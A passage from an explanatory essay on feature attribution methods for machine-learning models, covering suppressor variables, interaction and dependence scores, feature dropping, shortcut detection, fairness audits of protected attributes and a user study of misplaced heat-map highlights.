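This improves on a single score, because readers who see the second row will not think that x₂ predicts y by itself. But the parts do not show whether a feature affects the target. The review session raises a student's points and the suppressor has no effect on y, yet all the credit for both is counted as dependence. The encryption key gets the same scores as a coin. The division also depends on the scale of the target. In the fabric and white wall example, the wall's credit is all dependence if the target is the logarithm of the fabric's reflectance. If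 the target is the reflectance itself, part of that credit becomes interaction, because the model has to divide instead of subtract.

The review session is also a problem for several of the repairs. It is not fully independent of the result, since those who attended get 2 or 6 points and the others get 0 or 4. But patterns and FIRM use only covariances or averages, so they would give it a score of zero. With Gaussian variables, effects that cancel in this way leave no association. The statistical association property would then require a score of zero for a feature that causes the target.

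Such cancellation occurs in real data. König and colleagues analyzed 6,496 wines with ten chemical measurements and a quality score. Residual sugar had one of the two highest total scores, mostly because of its combination with other features. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on predicted quality, which cancel unless the model includes both. Citric acidity, by contrast, was among the best predictors by itself but had a total score near zero, because other features, chiefly volatile acidity, could replace it. In data on house prices in 20,433 Californian districts, longitude and latitude scored highest, mostly through interaction, because locating a house requires both.

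Knowing the value of every set of features would not be enough to find these parts. König and colleagues constructed two datasets in which each of two features explains half the variance alone and both together explain all of it. In one, the features are independent and their effects add up. In the other, they are correlated and also interact, and the contributions of the correlation and the interaction cancel exactly. Shapley values computed from explained variance are therefore identical for both datasets.

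The method needs only three additional model fits for each feature or group of features. But it describes the data rather than a particular model or prediction, so a bank could not use it to find out how its own model treats an applicant.

### Dropping inputs and finding shortcuts

Someone who wants to shorten a form or save the cost of a blood test needs to know how much accuracy would fall without a given feature. Crediting a suppressor is helpful here, because dropping every feature unassociated with the target would lower accuracy by ten percentage points in the Gaussian example. The right score is the accuracy lost after retraining without the feature, rather than the feature's weight, which depends on its units. Dropping one feature at a time and then recalculating is also safer, because citric and volatile acidity can each look dispensable while the other is present.

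Dropping features that are irrelevant in Kohavi and John's sense can improve a model. On an artificial problem, a decision-tree program had an error rate of 24.3% with three relevant and three irrelevant features, and 11.1% with only the relevant ones. But some irrelevant features are worth keeping. A feature that equals 1 in every case is independent of everything, yet a linear classifier whose decision threshold is fixed at zero can use the weight on that feature as an adjustable threshold, and may fail without it. Kohavi and John think such cases are rare.

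Crediting a suppressor is a false alarm, however, when the goal is to find shortcuts, which are associations the model relies on that will disappear elsewhere. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method can't identify confounders unless it can first determine which features are associated with the target. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that a conventional method highlights and that are also associated with the target. This filter would keep a watermark that is more common on dogs than on cats but drop one that is equally common on both. It would also miss a shortcut that predicts the target only in combination with another feature, such as a tag whose meaning depends on the camera.

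A model that uses a suppressor can lose accuracy in a new setting, because it relies on the suppressor's relation to the noise. Suppose the classifier from the Gaussian example is moved to a hospital where the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. Its accuracy falls from 96.9% to 80.9%, below the 86.8% of a classifier that never had x₂. If the correlation there is −0.8 instead of 0.8, accuracy falls to 74.3%. Anyone planning to move a model should know which inputs it uses to cancel noise, so a score of zero for x₂ would be misleading.

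### Auditing a protected attribute

In the blood-pressure example, the best model corrects each reading for age, so most attribution methods credit age. Whether age's score is useful to an auditor depends on the rule the auditor enforces.

The score is correct evidence of a violation if the rule forbids age as an input. It is misleading if the rule instead requires people of different ages to get similar results, because the output is independent of age. The auditor can confirm this independence without any attribution method by comparing the outputs of different age groups.

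Acting on the misleading score could create the unfairness the auditor wants to prevent. Suppose the hospital removes age and flags everyone with a reading above 145. Normal pressure is 140 for an 80-year-old and 120 for a 40-year-old, so the hospital flags the older patient at 5 above normal but the younger one only at 25 above. With age in the model, the same margin above normal applies to both.

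This defence of the model assumes that the rise in pressure with age is harmless. If high pressure harms older people as much as younger people, subtracting the normal value for their age hides a risk, and the auditor should object. The arithmetic and attribution scores are the same in both cases, so the auditor needs medical knowledge to decide. A score of zero for age would not show that the model is acceptable either, because other features can act as proxies for age.

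### Discovery and advice

In scientific discovery, researchers want to know how a feature relates to the target in nature. Crediting a suppressor misleads them if they take the credit as a sign of a direct link. But a strict one-feature standard can also hide the gene interactions they hope attribution will reveal, because it requires a score of zero for every gene that is not associated with the disease by itself.

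Researchers can at least use the division by König and colleagues to find which features they have to study together. An experiment can then separate the cases that the division leaves mixed. If a school assigned students to the review session at random, those who attended would score 2 points higher on average. If a clinic assigned breakfasts at random, the number of patients with diabetes would stay the same, but the clinic would learn how much a meal distorts the glucose test. So credit for a suppressor can lead to a discovery about the measurement, if researchers recognize that the feature is a suppressor.

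People who want advice on what to change usually care about changes in the world. In the bank example, x₂ has a weight of 1, so an attribution method may suggest that higher one-off costs would raise the customer's result. The customer could raise it by lying about the cost of the repair but not by paying for a more expensive one, so this is bad advice for both the customer and the bank. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no feasible change to a suppressor has a systematic effect on the model's decision, or any effect on the target. The loose electrode example shows that their claim about the decision is too general, but it holds for the repair.

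The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues favoured marginal Shapley values, but it set one feature to its average and left the rest alone. This corresponds to editing an application form rather than changing an applicant's life, so the result does not show that such scores give good advice about the world. Credit for a suppressor does help with correcting a recording error. If the bank had recorded a repair of 300 as zero, a high score for x₂ would point the customer to the entry that needs correcting.

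### Evidence from users

No published user study appears to have measured the harm from crediting suppressors. The warnings rest on argument and imagined cases. For example, Wilming and colleagues worry that a pathologist who sees a heat map of a tissue sample will look for familiar patterns in it and ignore unfamiliar ones, and that false beliefs will reinforce each other as a result.

The closest experiment tested wrong highlights in general. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people saw wavy curves and predicted how an AI would classify each one. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and the rest was random. A heat map highlighted a stretch of the same length, but for some groups the highlight was shifted sideways and only partly covered the correct stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback,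 participants made 20 predictions without feedback. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were clearly less accurate with 70% or 55% highlights than with perfect ones, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, many participants did little better than chance.

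The experiment shows that misplaced credit can stop people from learning how an AI decides. The result does not apply directly to suppressors, because a suppressor influences a model's output, while the wrongly highlighted parts of the curve had no influence on the AI's decisions. The experiment also used no trained model, since the researchers fixed each classification in advance. Baer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds or architectural styles, but those explanations were deliberately wrong.

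A direct test would show two groups the same accurate model, with scores that differ only in whether the suppressor gets credit. Participants would say whether they trust the model, whether the suppressor is related to the disease, and what would happen to the output if someone edited the suppressor's value. If both sides of the dispute are right about what the scores convey, the group that sees the suppressor credited should do worse on the first two questions and better on the third.
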